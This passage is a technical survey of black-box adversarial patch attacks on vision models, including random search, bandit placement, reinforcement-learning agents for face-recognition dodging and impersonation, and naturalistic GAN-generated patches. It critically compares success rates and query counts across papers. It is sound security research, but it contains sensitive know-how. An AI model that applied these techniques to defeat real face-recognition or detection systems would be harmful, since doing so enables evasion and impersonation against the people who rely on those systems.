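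Patch-RS doesn't seem to need careful tuning. When Croce and colleagues used nine of every ten steps to move the patch and one to paint it, untargeted success on VGG was still 76.8 per cent. Replacing its patch updates with those of Square Attack, a general-purpose random search that starts from vertical stripes, lowered success by only about two percentage points.

### Counting the queries

In the targeted test on ResNet, Patch-RS succeeded on nine times as many images as PatchAttack, with a similar average number of queries (30,290 against 31,690). Dividing the average number of queries by the success rate gives the queries needed per successful attack, which was about 54,500 for Patch-RS and 528,000 for PatchAttack. On VGG, the figures were about 31,500 and 587,000. The plain average favours PatchAttack because its failed runs may stop early, while a failed Patch-RS run always uses the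 full 50,000 queries.

Croce and colleagues averaged the number of queries over all 500 pictures, including the failures. If an attack succeeds only on easy pictures, averaging over the successes alone makes it appear to need few queries, and a few failures can change the average a lot. Another of their attacks, which alters 50 scattered pixels, succeeded in 97.4 per cent of attempts on VGG. Its average was 497 queries over the successes and 745 over all pictures, while the median rose only from 80 to 86.

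Yang and colleagues don't state how they counted the 27 per cent of pictures that ResNet50 had mislabelled before the untargeted attack. If they included these in the average as zero queries, the textured attack needed an average of about 1,560 queries for each picture it had to attack, not 1,137.

In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues propose three questions to check whether success rates from different papers are comparable: does success require a wrong label, is the number of queries limited, and is the amount of change to the image limited? They list PatchAttack as having neither limit. This is too harsh, because Yang and colleagues set a maximum number of queries and a maximum number of patches of fixed size. The covered area is the most important limit for patches, so a targeted success rate of 99.7 per cent with up to ten patches can't be compared directly with 72.7 per cent with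 one.

### Evolution, gradient estimates and bandits

Random search that keeps one solution and tries one change at a time is the simplest kind of evolutionary strategy, in which a program mutates candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. *CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) evolves a patch from semi-transparent coloured circles so that it blends into the picture. It chooses the patch's location by simulated annealing, which accepts some changes that make the result worse early on and fewer as the search continues. Williams and Li claim results as good as or better than those of the leading methods of the time, with a smaller $L_2$ distance from the original picture. Blending in is a different goal from saving queries, since it limits which patterns that might fool the classifier the patch can use.

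Other researchers have continued to estimate gradients. The attacker changes the patch slightly in a random direction, queries the classifier and uses the change in its output to estimate how to adjust the pixel values. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) used an estimator called ZO-AdaMM to make universal patches that lowered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 68 to 34 per cent. Croce and colleagues had already tested the same estimator on targeted universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels. It succeeded in 45.8 per cent of tests on VGG and 6.0 per cent on ResNet, compared with 70.8 and 30.4 per cent for Patch-RS.

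A more recent attack, PatchBandit, comes from MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. It tries to hide an object from a detector and treats placement as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and observes the reward only for the option it chose. PatchBandit divides the picture into a grid and describes each location by four numbers, which reflect how near it is to an object, how much they overlap, how varied the surrounding pixels are and whether the location touches the border. It then repeats these steps:

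1. Draw one plausible set of weights for the four numbers, based on the rewards so far, and choose the location that scores highest with those weights. This is called Thompson sampling. The draws vary widely at first, so the program explores, and become more consistent as evidence accumulates.
2. Try several random variations of the patch at that location, and move the pixels towards the variations that most reduced the detector's confidence in the object.
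3. Update the estimate of the weights, and enlarge the patch if progress has stalled.

The attack counted as successful if the confidence fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or less. It succeeded on 77.5 per cent of images against YOLOv5, 89.7 per cent against Faster R-CNN and 59.1 per cent against YOLOS, a detector based on a vision transformer.

The placement model contributed little to these rates. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that ignores the four numbers and usually picks the best location found so far, but occasionally picks one at random. This rule reached 78.9, 89.6 and 61.3 per cent. The model halved the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN, from 353 to 177, but made almost no difference on the other two detectors. The model also located objects using the dataset's hand-drawn boxes, which a real black-box attacker might not have.

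The query counts for PatchBandit also seem inconsistent. For what appears to be the same attack on YOLOv5, one table gives a median of 1,079 queries and another gives 49. For Faster R-CNN, the numbers are 177 and 8. In both cases the larger number is about 22 times the smaller, so the smaller numbers probably count rounds of the algorithm, each of which takes about 22 queries. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the figure of 49 to claim an improvement of over three orders of magnitude on an earlier attack that needed about 110,000 queries. With 1,079 queries, the improvement is about a hundredfold. The two attacks also have different goals, since the earlier one made a universal patch.

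### When a learned policy should help

Training a policy is most likely to be worthwhile if the attacker can reuse it. PatchAttack trains a new agent for every patch, so the training has to be worthwhile within a single search. A patch attacker could instead train a policy on many pictures and then continue searching on each new one. This combination worked best for Bello and colleagues on the travelling salesman problem. Some of a target class's 30 textures probably work better than others on a given network, whatever the picture, and a reusable policy could try those first. The best location depends more on the picture, so the policy would need the picture as an input.

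Whether this saves queries depends on how many pictures the attacker has. Croce and colleagues describe the budget of the universal version of Patch-RS as 100,000 queries, but each of its 100,000 steps tests the patch on 30 pictures, so one patch for one target class takes 3 million queries. With the same number, an attacker could fool VGG on about 95 pictures individually, using smaller patches and about 31,500 queries per success. Training a shared policy could take just as many queries, and those should also be counted in the average.

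To separate the effect of the search method from that of the patch content, researchers would have to test both search methods with both kinds of patch. They would keep the network, pictures, target labels, number and size of patches, and tuning effort the same in every test. They would stop each attack at its first success and report the share of pictures fooled after each number of queries, so that no stopping rule could distort an average.

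The most useful missing experiment is random search over the texture dictionary. Patch-RS would need only a small change, to propose a different texture or crop instead of a coloured square. Yang and colleagues tried Metropolis–Hastings sampling, but not a search that keeps only improvements and takes gradually smaller steps. If such a search matched the agent's success rate with as few queries, training a new policy for every patch would be unnecessary.

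## Reinforcement learning against face and video recognition

PatchAttack's agent could choose, crop and place ready-made textures but couldn't change them. Several later attacks also train an agent by policy gradient, but give it different choices. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) targets face recognition. Its agent places the patch and adjusts a gradient attack on surrogate models, and that attack generates the patch's pattern. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) places ordinary viewer comments on a video. *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) places company logos restyled to suit the attack.

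| Attack | What the agent chooses | Where the inserted content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Position, step size, weights of the surrogates | Gradients of the surrogates |
| Chen and colleagues | Position and transparency of each comment | A captioning program that ignores the target model |
| Cao and colleagues | Position, size, logo and style | Real logos, restyled and then optimised pixel by pixel |

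### Position and pattern on a face

A face-recognition network turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. The system compares this list with those of known people and returns the name of the closest match. Wei and colleagues used a database of 5,752 people, each of whom was a possible label. As with Sharif and colleagues' glasses, an attacker may want to avoid recognition (dodging) or pass as a specific other person (impersonation).

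Wei and colleagues first used 1,000 face photographs to test whether an attacker can choose a patch's position and pattern separately. They fixed a patch close to a facial feature, such as an eye or eyebrow, and optimised its pixels. The patterns tended to look like altered versions of that feature. A patch beside an eye developed an eye-like shape, and one on an eyebrow resembled an eyebrow of a different shape. The researchers then tried finished patterns at every permitted position on the face. The patterns worked only near their original positions, and the score for the false identity fell as the patch moved away.

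They show these findings on a few example faces and do not measure how common the effect is. In a later test, moving finished patches of 25 × 30 pixels by five pixels lowered dodging success from 96.65 to 79.24 per cent on the network FaceNet and from 72.09 to 53.11 per cent on the network ArcFace50. Karmon and colleagues' image-specific patches had stopped working after a shift of one pixel. Wei and colleagues had smoothed their patterns for printing, which probably made them more tolerant of such shifts.

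How much a pattern depends on its position therefore varies with how the attacker makes it. Optimising at a single position doesn't test whether the pattern works elsewhere, whereas Brown and colleagues averaged over many positions and got a sticker that worked in all of them. The face experiments are good evidence that an attacker who moves an image-specific patch should redraw it, but not that every effective pattern needs its own position.

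### Surrogate models draw the patch

A 25 × 30 patch holds 2,250 colour values. Instead of searching for these through queries, Wei and colleagues let a white-box attack on $n$ surrogate models compute them. It increases the weighted loss

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\ell_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the weight of surrogate $i$. For dodging, $\ell_i$ is 1 minus the score that the surrogate gives the true identity. For impersonation, it is the score of the target identity. The attack takes 150 steps of the form

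$$g\leftarrow \mu g+\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1},\qquad p\leftarrow p+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $g$ is a running sum of gradients, discounted by $\mu$ at each step. The sum keeps the update direction steadier than a single gradient would.

With three surrogates, the agent has to choose only six numbers: two coordinates, one step size and three weights. The agent is a U-Net, a type of network that takes in a picture and returns maps of the same size. It produces one map per surrogate, $M_1,\dots,M_n$, from which Wei and colleagues derive three policies:

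1. For the position, they apply softmax to the pixels of each map and average the results, which gives every position a probability. They set this to zero wherever the patch would cover the eyes, mouth or other key features, because a system that checks for a live person may need to see them.
2. For the weights, they take the mean of each map and apply softmax across the means. The agent draws each weight from a narrow normal distribution around the resulting value.
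3. For the step size, a fully connected layer turns the position probabilities into probabilities for 20 values between 0.01 and 0.2.

The first two policies can share one set of maps because they use different aspects of it. Adding 1 to every pixel of the first map leaves its position probabilities unchanged, but raises the first surrogate's weight from 0.33 to 0.58 if the three maps previously had equal means.

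In each round, the agent draws five sets of choices. The surrogates draw a new patch for each set, and the attacker submits the five patched faces to the target. The reward $R$ is the same quantity as $\ell_i$, but computed from the target's score. The update to the agent's weights $\theta$ follows the estimated gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}R_n\sum_{t=1}^{3}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi^t\big(a_t^{(n)}\big)$$

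where $\pi^1$, $\pi^2$ and $\pi^3$ are the three policies and $a_t^{(n)}$ is what policy $t$ chose in sample $n$. Unlike PatchAttack's update, this formula has no baseline, so even the worst of the five samples gets some reinforcement. Five samples are also very few for estimating such a gradient. The attack runs for at most 50 rounds, or 250 queries, and stops early if it succeeds.

### How much depends on the surrogates

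Wei and colleagues attacked four open face-recognition networks, each time using the other three as surrogates, individually or together. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Surrogate | Dodging, FaceNet | Dodging, CosFace50 | Impersonation, FaceNet | Impersonation, CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | – | 11.47 (72) | – | 8.70 (75) |
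| ArcFace34 | 84.97 (17) | 23.61 (52) | 58.53 (25) | 28.31 (69) |
| ArcFace50 | 89.37 (14) | 33.45 (45) | 53.52 (28) | 28.30 (53) |
| CosFace50 | 85.91 (15) | – | 59.21 (31) | – |
| All three others | 96.65 (11) | 62.50 (23) | 72.83 (27) | 40.08 (77) |

Patches made using CosFace50 as the surrogate dodged FaceNet in 85.91 per cent of cases, but patches made using FaceNet dodged CosFace50 in only 11.47 per cent. The agent and its search were the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the networks, and FaceNet is easy to attack but a poor surrogate. Using all three surrogates nearly doubled the dodging rate on CosFace50 compared with the best single one. Against a commercial face-recognition service, dodging succeeded for 52.19 per cent of images with four surrogates and 10.37 per cent with FaceNet alone.

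The query averages include only successful attacks. If every failed attack used its full 250 queries, the average over all images would be about 19 for dodging FaceNet and 108 for dodging CosFace50. For impersonation on CosFace50, it would be about 181 queries per image, or 450 per successful attack.

The agent may also have learned little in the 11 queries for FaceNet. The attack makes five queries per round, so a typical successful attack lasted two or three rounds and updated the agent only once or twice before the final patch. The U-Net starts with random weights for every image. Much of the success may therefore come from trying a few positions with patches that already transfer well. Wei and colleagues don't compare the trained agent with one that makes the same kinds of choices at random, which would show how much the training contributed.

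In another of their experiments, the agent chose only the position, with equal weights and a fixed step size, and the average success rate was still 69.80 per cent. The full method's dodging rates on the four open networks average 76 per cent, so if both averages cover the same attacks, choosing the weights and step size added about six points. They also tested GenAP, which designs a patch on surrogates for a fixed region of the face and makes no queries to the target. Its dodging rate was 56.50 per cent on CosFace50, only six points below the full method, but 58.50 per cent on FaceNet, where the full method did far better. GenAP usually covers the area around the eyes and produces its patterns differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement either.

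PatchAttack succeeded about as often as the new method but used far more queries. It dodged FaceNet in 94.54 per cent of cases with 1,204 queries and CosFace50 in 61.43 per cent with 1,632. But PatchAttack used no surrogate models, whereas the new method runs 150 gradient steps on up to three of them before each query. The new method therefore mostly replaces queries to the target with computation on the attacker's own machine. This is an advantage if good surrogates are available and queries must be kept to a minimum, but it doesn't show that the new agent searches better.

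Wei and colleagues also improved their finished patches without an agent, by using them as starting points for an attack that estimates the target's gradient from queries. This raised impersonation success on FaceNet from 72.83 to 87.37 per cent, but it also raised the average number of queries from 27 to 1,311. The same gradient estimation from a random start reached only 50.52 per cent success.

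An attacker can also avoid both reinforcement learning and a separate search for every face. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) build a universal forehead patch by adding soft grey blobs one at a time, choosing them greedily to lower the similarity score. They use about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model and claim that the patch also deceives a FaceNet model they had not queried. The search takes about a thousand times as many queries as the 11 above, but the attacker runs it only once because the patch is meant to work on many faces.

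### Viewer comments on a video

On some video sites, viewers' comments, called bullet-screen comments, scroll across the picture from right to left. Chen and colleagues chose them because viewers are used to seeing them. A captioning program writes the text from the video's first frame, without using any information about the model under attack. The comments are white, in a fixed font and size, and move one pixel to the left per frame.

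The agent chooses a horizontal position, a vertical position and a transparency for each of four comments. That makes twelve choices in a row, as many as PatchAttack makes for three grey rectangles, and the policy is again an LSTM with a fully connected layer. The attack optimises only the placement and transparency, not the wording or the shapes of the letters. The reward is

$$r=\ln(1-p_y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{IoU}$$

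where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and IoU measures how much the comments overlap. With the chosen value of $\lambda=0.001$, the second term is tiny. Lowering $p_y$ from 0.90 to 0.89 raises the reward by about 0.1, a hundred times as much as removing an overlap of 1. The comments stay apart mainly because Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if there is no overlap.

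The tests used two collections of short clips of human actions, UCF-101 with 101 classes and HMDB-51 with 51, and attacked two correctly recognised clips per class. All attacks were untargeted. The first two baselines were random placement and basin hopping, which makes a random jump, improves the result locally and then accepts or rejects it. The third, a simplified version of PatchAttack, used the agent to place a single white square. The table shows the percentage of clips misclassified.

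| Clips | Model | Comments, learned | Comments, random | Comments, basin hopping | White square, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 90.1 | 68.8 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| UCF-101 | LRCN | 99.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| UCF-101 | I3D-Slow | 96.5 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 91.2 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| HMDB-51 | LRCN | 99.0 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 96.9 |
| HMDB-51 | I3D-Slow | 99.0 | 98.0 | 91.1 | 100.0 |

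The random version had as many tries as the agent had queries, so this is a more direct test of learning than Wei and colleagues provide. The agent did better in all six cases. Its lead was 21 points for C3D on UCF-101, but Chen and colleagues tuned the number, size and font of the comments on that combination. In the other five cases, the lead was between one and eight points. The test may also favour the agent slightly. If the random version got the agent's average number of queries on every clip, only the agent could use more on difficult clips.

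Random placement alone fooled the models on 69 to 98 per cent of clips, so these models are very sensitive to white text. Chen and colleagues didn't test a stepwise random search like Patch-RS, so the results don't show that an attacker needs a trained policy.

The learned comments covered 4.8 to 7.5 per cent of the picture and the white square covered 11.5 to 16.9 per cent, although the researchers say they gave both the same area. The difference may be because comments can lie partly outside the frame. The learned comments needed 949 to 4,273 queries on average, but one of these values looks wrong. For LRCN on UCF-101, the table lists 1,673 queries, more than basin hopping's 1,335, whereas the researchers claim a saving of over 22 per cent in the text. The table also lists 1,673 for I3D-Slow, so the LRCN figure may be a copying error.

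### Restyled logos

Cao and colleagues wanted targeted attacks as well, and they put more of the target class into the inserted object. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker starts from a small random image and changes it through queries until the video model gives it the target label when it fills the whole screen. Repeating this produces five "style images".
2. An agent makes five choices: two coordinates, one of five sizes, one of 100 logos and one of the five style images. Style transfer then gives the logo the colours and local patterns of the style image. The attacker places the result on every frame.
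3. If the video still doesn't get the target label, the attacker adjusts the logo's pixels. Each step adds or subtracts a faint wave pattern within the logo and keeps the change if the target's probability rises.

For a targeted attack, the reward in the second stage is

$$R=\ln p_{t}-0.004\,a-0.2\,d$$

where $p_t$ is the target's probability, $a$ is the logo's area in pixels, and $d$ is its distance in pixels from the nearest corner of the picture. The largest logo is 32 × 32 pixels and the smallest 24 × 24. Choosing the smallest gains 1.8 in reward, as much as multiplying the target's probability by six. Moving five pixels closer to the corner is worth as much as multiplying it by 2.7. The agent may therefore give up a good deal of attacking power to keep the logo small and out of the way. When Cao and colleagues removed the distance penalty, targeted success after the second stage rose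 to 19 per cent on one model, from about 9 per cent with both penalties.

In the stated setting, the attacker sees only the top label and its score, but this reward requires the target's probability even when another class is on top. The targeted attack therefore needs more information than the setting allows.

The main tests used 100 clips from each of the same two collections. The results below are percentages for the version whose third stage limits the largest change to any pixel.

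| Clips | Model | Targeted, after stage 2 | Targeted, after stage 3 | Untargeted, after stage 2 | Untargeted, after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 9 | 49 | 81 | 97 |
| UCF-101 | I3D | 6 | 42 | 85 | 97 |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 14 | 63 | 90 | 98 |
| HMDB-51 | I3D | 18 | 69 | 96 | 100 |

The agent's choices are usually enough for an untargeted attack but rarely produce a chosen label. Most targeted successes come from the third stage, which involves no reinforcement learning and uses most of the queries. For C3D on UCF-101, successful targeted attacks took about 26,400 queries on average, compared with 2,700 for those that succeeded in the first two stages.

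Cao and colleagues also adapted the comment attack to targeted use. It succeeded on 14 to 21 per cent of clips, slightly more than the logo attack did before its third stage, but took about 28,000 to 34,000 queries. They attribute these results to the limited search space of reinforcement learning, since drawing more samples raised the number of queries without improving success much. This is plausible, but the limit comes from the options the attacker gives the agent. There may be no position at which a white comment produces a particular action label, whatever search method is used.

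Changing the pixels from the start worked better still. In the supplement, Cao and colleagues report that Croce and colleagues' random search, adapted to video and covering the same area, succeeded in 76 per cent of cases with about 4,300 queries. They consider both figures better than their own but object that the patch's random colours look much less natural than a logo. They don't specify the model or whether the attack was targeted. The comparison makes sense only for targeted attacks, because the untargeted logo attack succeeded far more often than 76 per cent.

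*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping group, keeps the agent that chooses and places the logo but replaces the third stage with a random search that adds small squares. Tang and colleagues claim better results than other patch attacks on four video datasets. In both versions, the logo starts as a real trademark but ends up as an optimised patch. Even before the pixel search, its style comes from an image that the attacker adjusted to fool the model.

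### Newer agents for image classifiers

Newer work on image classifiers has mostly moved away from a single visible patch. The 2026 bandit attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues does use one, but it targets object detectors. The attacks below change scattered pixels, small squares or the whole picture. They are still relevant to patches because several train an agent that the attacker can reuse, which PatchAttack does not do.

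In *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024) trained agents to change up to 32 single pixels in 32 × 32 pictures of traffic signs. The agent loses one point per change, gains ten for causing a wrong label and loses ten if it never causes one. Over the whole of training, attacks on three networks succeeded about 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and successful attacks changed six to nine pixels on average. As a defence, the researchers made the classifier output random scores for the wrong classes. This helped the attacker for some classes, but not consistently across the networks. The researchers appear to have trained only one agent per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

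An agent can also learn to undo its own mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), the agent divides the picture into 2 × 2 pixel squares and decides at each step how many squares to add noise to and how many to remove it from. It ranks the squares by how much the true class's probability changes when noise is added to each one. Its reward is the shift in probability towards other classes, divided by the increase in the $L_2$ size of the change. The researchers train the agent on 80 per cent of the validation pictures and test it on the rest.

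Sarkar and colleagues claim the lowest average number of queries among comparable attacks on three convolutional networks, but they apparently don't count every evaluation of the classifier as a query. Their attack measures the effect of noise in each 2 × 2-pixel square, and a 224 × 224 picture has 12,544 of these squares. Each measurement would normally take a separate evaluation, yet the whole attack has a limit of 3,500 queries. They describe the measurement as one fast parallel operation, but the owner of an online classifier would probably count each evaluation as a query.

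The opposite approach is to train a new agent for each picture but learn more from every query. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, add a faint pattern to the whole picture. They store every pattern tried, with its reward, and train a small network, the critic, to predict the reward of new patterns. They then train the agent on the critic's predictions, updating it 120 times for each real query. PatchAttack, by contrast, needs new queries for each policy update.

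On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, this attack needed a median of 50 queries against a ResNet-18, compared with 67 for Square Attack, which uses random search. Both succeeded on every image. However, Krone and colleagues had tuned their attack's settings on the same network and dataset, but ran Square Attack with its recommended settings. They also claim 22.5 per cent fewer median queries against a vision transformer on ImageNet.

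*RLGPA* (Zhou, He et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent learns something reusable. Its attacker sees only the final label. It starts with a heavily altered picture that already gets the wrong label and restores the original pixel values group by group, undoing any restoration that brings back a label the attacker doesn't want. Large groups save queries early on but are more likely to spoil the attack later, so the agent chooses among seven ways of forming and ordering the groups rather than choosing pixels. These options mean the same thing for every picture, so the agent can apply what it has learned to new ones.

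The agent succeeded on 61 per cent of pictures in a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that could change only 1 per cent of the colour values, about 31 numbers. An evolutionary method succeeded on 25 per cent under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues also tested the agent on a fixed set of pictures with its learning switched off. After training on 40 other pictures, the median number of values it changed fell from 165 to 23. Performance got significantly worse when they hid or shuffled the agent's information about the state of the attack, so the agent was using that information and not just benefiting from a good set of restoration methods.

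## Optimised patches made to look like real objects

Freely optimising a patch's pixels usually produces an odd-looking pattern, which is a problem if the attacker wants people to overlook the patch. To make it look ordinary, the attacker can keep every pixel close to its value in a chosen picture, or use an image generator to produce the patch and change only the generator's input numbers.

### Staying close to a chosen picture

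Brown and colleagues proposed a hard limit for disguising their universal sticker. The attacker maximises the same average log-probability as before, but only over patches that satisfy

$$\lVert p-p_{\text{orig}}\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the picture that the patch should resemble. No colour value may move by $\epsilon$ or more. For the tie-dye sticker, however, they describe a different method, which minimises the $L_2$ distance to a tie-dye pattern during training.

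These constraints permit different changes. A 50 × 50 patch holds 7,500 colour values, and changing every one by 0.06 gives an $L_2$ distance of 5.2. Turning nine pixels from black to white gives the same distance but would break the $L_\infty$ limit. Minimising the $L_2$ distance also sets no maximum on it, so the optimiser can move the patch further from the tie-dye whenever that raises the target's probability enough. The disguised sticker still had to be much larger than the plain one.

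Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, returned to the hard limit. Their attack, VRAP, is untargeted and fits a patch to one picture:

$$\max_{\lVert p-\bar p\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \min_{i,j,\lambda,\gamma}\ J\big(x+_{i,j}\lambda p^{\gamma},\,y\big)$$

Here $\bar p$ is a real image such as a logo, $x+_{i,j}$ means pasting into the picture $x$ at position $(i,j)$, and $J$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. The factor $\lambda$ and the exponent $\gamma$ change the brightness to imitate printing. At each step, the attacker adjusts the patch to raise the loss for the least favourable nearby position and an unfavourable brightness. A further term should keep the patch smooth. As printed, it would make the patch less smooth, because it adds the differences between neighbouring pixels to a quantity that the attacker maximises, so the sign is probably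 a misprint.

The largest limit in the main results, $\epsilon=16$, presumably means 16 grey levels out of 255. This still allows a large combined change. A patch 67 pixels wide holds 13,467 colour values, and with values scaled from 0 to 1, moving each by 16 levels can shift a weighted sum by about 845 times the average weight. Changing a whole 224 × 224 picture by one level can shift it by about 590 times the average weight.

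With this limit and a relative patch size of 0.3, VRAP fooled VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2 on over 90 per cent of pictures. Wang and Wang don't make clear whether 0.3 is the patch's share of the picture's width or of its area, so the patch could have covered either 9 or 30 per cent of the picture. The patches also worked at almost every tested position on VGG-16 and at around 80 per cent of positions on the other networks.

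Their 100 per cent success rate on VGG-16 doesn't fit their definition, which divides by all the pictures in the set and counts a success only if VGG-16 still labels the picture correctly with the unaltered logo added. VGG-16 labelled only 90.4 per cent of the 1,000 pictures correctly to begin with, so they probably left out the ones it already got wrong.

For the physical test, Wang and Wang printed patches for a water bottle, a roll of toilet paper and a computer mouse. ResNet-18 recognised each object beside the original picture but not beside the altered one, and the researchers saw no difference between the two prints. The test shows that such small changes can survive printing, but three objects are too few to show how often they do.

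In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom and colleagues replace the hard limit with penalties. They train a U-Net to turn a "seed" picture into a patch by minimising

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid x_{\text{adv}})+\lambda_1\lVert G(s)-s\rVert_2+\lambda_2\lVert\phi(G(s))-\phi(s)\rVert_2$$

where $s$ is the seed, $G(s)$ is the patch and $\phi$ gives the internal features of a VGG16 network. The last two terms penalise differences from the seed in pixels and in features.

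A 64 × 64 pixel patch at the peak of a Grad-CAM heat map produced the target label in at least 99.5 per cent of cases on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and three vision transformers. Smaller patches were less reliable. At 32 × 32 pixels, they succeeded in 98.4 per cent of cases on one transformer, ViT-B/16, but 33.4 per cent on another, ViT-B/32. Moving the 32 × 32 patch to a random position cut the success rate on ResNet-50 from 97.8 to 5.0 per cent.

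This attack appears to require white-box access during training, although Kazoom and colleagues call it black-box. They update the U-Net with the gradient of a loss that includes the target's probability, which they describe as the victim model's own prediction. Computing that gradient requires backpropagation through the victim.

### Searching a generator for flowers

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and it trains against a discriminator network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN on 945 photographs of flowers from the web, then looked for a generated flower that would work as a universal patch.

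The search changes the generator's input $z$, a list of 128 numbers, and leaves its weights fixed:

$$\min_z\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x',y_{\text{target}})-\lambda\,\ell(x',y_{\text{source}})\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the generated flower $G(z)$ pasted in. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier is confident in the given label, so the attacker raises the target's probability and lowers that of the correct class, $y_{\text{source}}$. The search goes like this:

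1. Draw 128 numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and generate a flower.
2. Remove its background and paste it into the lower right corner of a batch of pictures.
3. Send the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator to the 128 numbers.
4. Move each number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss, and generate the flower again. Do this 20 times.
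5. If the flower gives enough of the batch the target label, test it on more pictures. Otherwise, start again with new random numbers.

A 128 × 128 flower has 49,152 colour values, but the attacker controls them only through 128 numbers. The search also stays close to its starting point, because 20 steps can move each number by at most 0.2, which is small compared with the spread of the random draws. With these settings, the attack must depend heavily on drawing many flowers and slightly improving the promising ones.

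Doan and colleagues used 100 pictures for the search and then tested the flowers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The flowers covered 10 to 20 per cent of each picture.

| Network | Target | Given target label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Custard apple | 94.14 |
| Inception-v3 | Artichoke | 94.51 |
| WideResNet50 | Pineapple | 94.21 |
| WideResNet50 | Conch | 95.13 |

The conch patch still succeeded in 92 to 97 per cent of pictures when moved to eight other positions. On VGG-16, the flower patches did about as well as Brown and colleagues' undisguised patches and much better than their disguised ones.

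The patches were less effective on networks not used in the search. In untargeted tests on 100 pictures, these networks had error rates of 36 to 80 per cent, apparently including pictures they mislabel without a patch. The lowest rate was for WideResNet50, which mislabels about 21 per cent of clean pictures, so the patch added only about 15 percentage points.

For a physical test, they printed the flowers on an ordinary printer and filmed them with an iPhone 6S. They claim that the classifier gave the target label in over 90 per cent of frames, across changes in lighting, distance and angle. They support this with demonstration videos, but do not report the number of scenes or break the results down by condition.

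The flower patches had to cover about a tenth of the picture to work well. When Doan and colleagues let the attack change the generator's weights too, the patches no longer had to look like flowers. These patches covered 2 per cent of the picture and made Inception-v3 output the target class in 98.1 per cent of cases, compared with 74.1 per cent for Karmon and colleagues' patches. A natural appearance therefore required roughly five times the area.

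### Feature-level adversaries

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, a generator that can produce pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They slightly adjusted the generator's input and changed the output of one of its middle layers. They call the results feature-level adversaries because changing that layer's output tends to alter whole features, such as stripes or coloured balls, rather than separate pixels.

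This gives the attacker more freedom than Doan and colleagues' search. The activations of a middle layer can take values that no input would produce, so the finished picture may be one that BigGAN would never generate on its own. Casper and colleagues therefore added penalties to the usual attack loss:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\ell(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),y_{\text{target}})\big]+L_{\text{reg}}$$

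$$L_{\text{reg}}=\lambda_1 TV(p)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{fake}}(p)+\lambda_3 H(C'(p))-\lambda_4\,\ell(C'(p),y_{\text{target}})$$

The change to the activations is $\delta$, and $A$ generates the patch $p$, transforms it by $t$ and pastes it into the photograph $x$ at location $l$. The classifier under attack is $C$, and $C'$ is an auxiliary classifier. The term $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{\text{fake}}$ penalises patches that BigGAN's discriminator scores as unrealistic. The entropy $H$ is low when $C'$ clearly recognises one class in the patch, and the last term discourages that class from being the target.

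Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 classifier with patches that covered a sixteenth of the image. They compared the full method with six reduced versions, making 250 universal patches with random target classes for each. They kept only the patches that ResNet50 did not classify as the target when given the patch alone. The version without a generator or disguise penalties, which is essentially Brown and colleagues' method, was the least effective at producing the target classification. Real photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, produced an average target confidence of only 0.0024.

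They also made 100 new patches, printed the ten with the highest average confidence, and photographed each one next to each of nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. Over the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target class was 0.312 with a standard deviation of 0.318, so some combinations worked well and many hardly worked at all. An average patch would probably have done worse, because only the top ten were printed.

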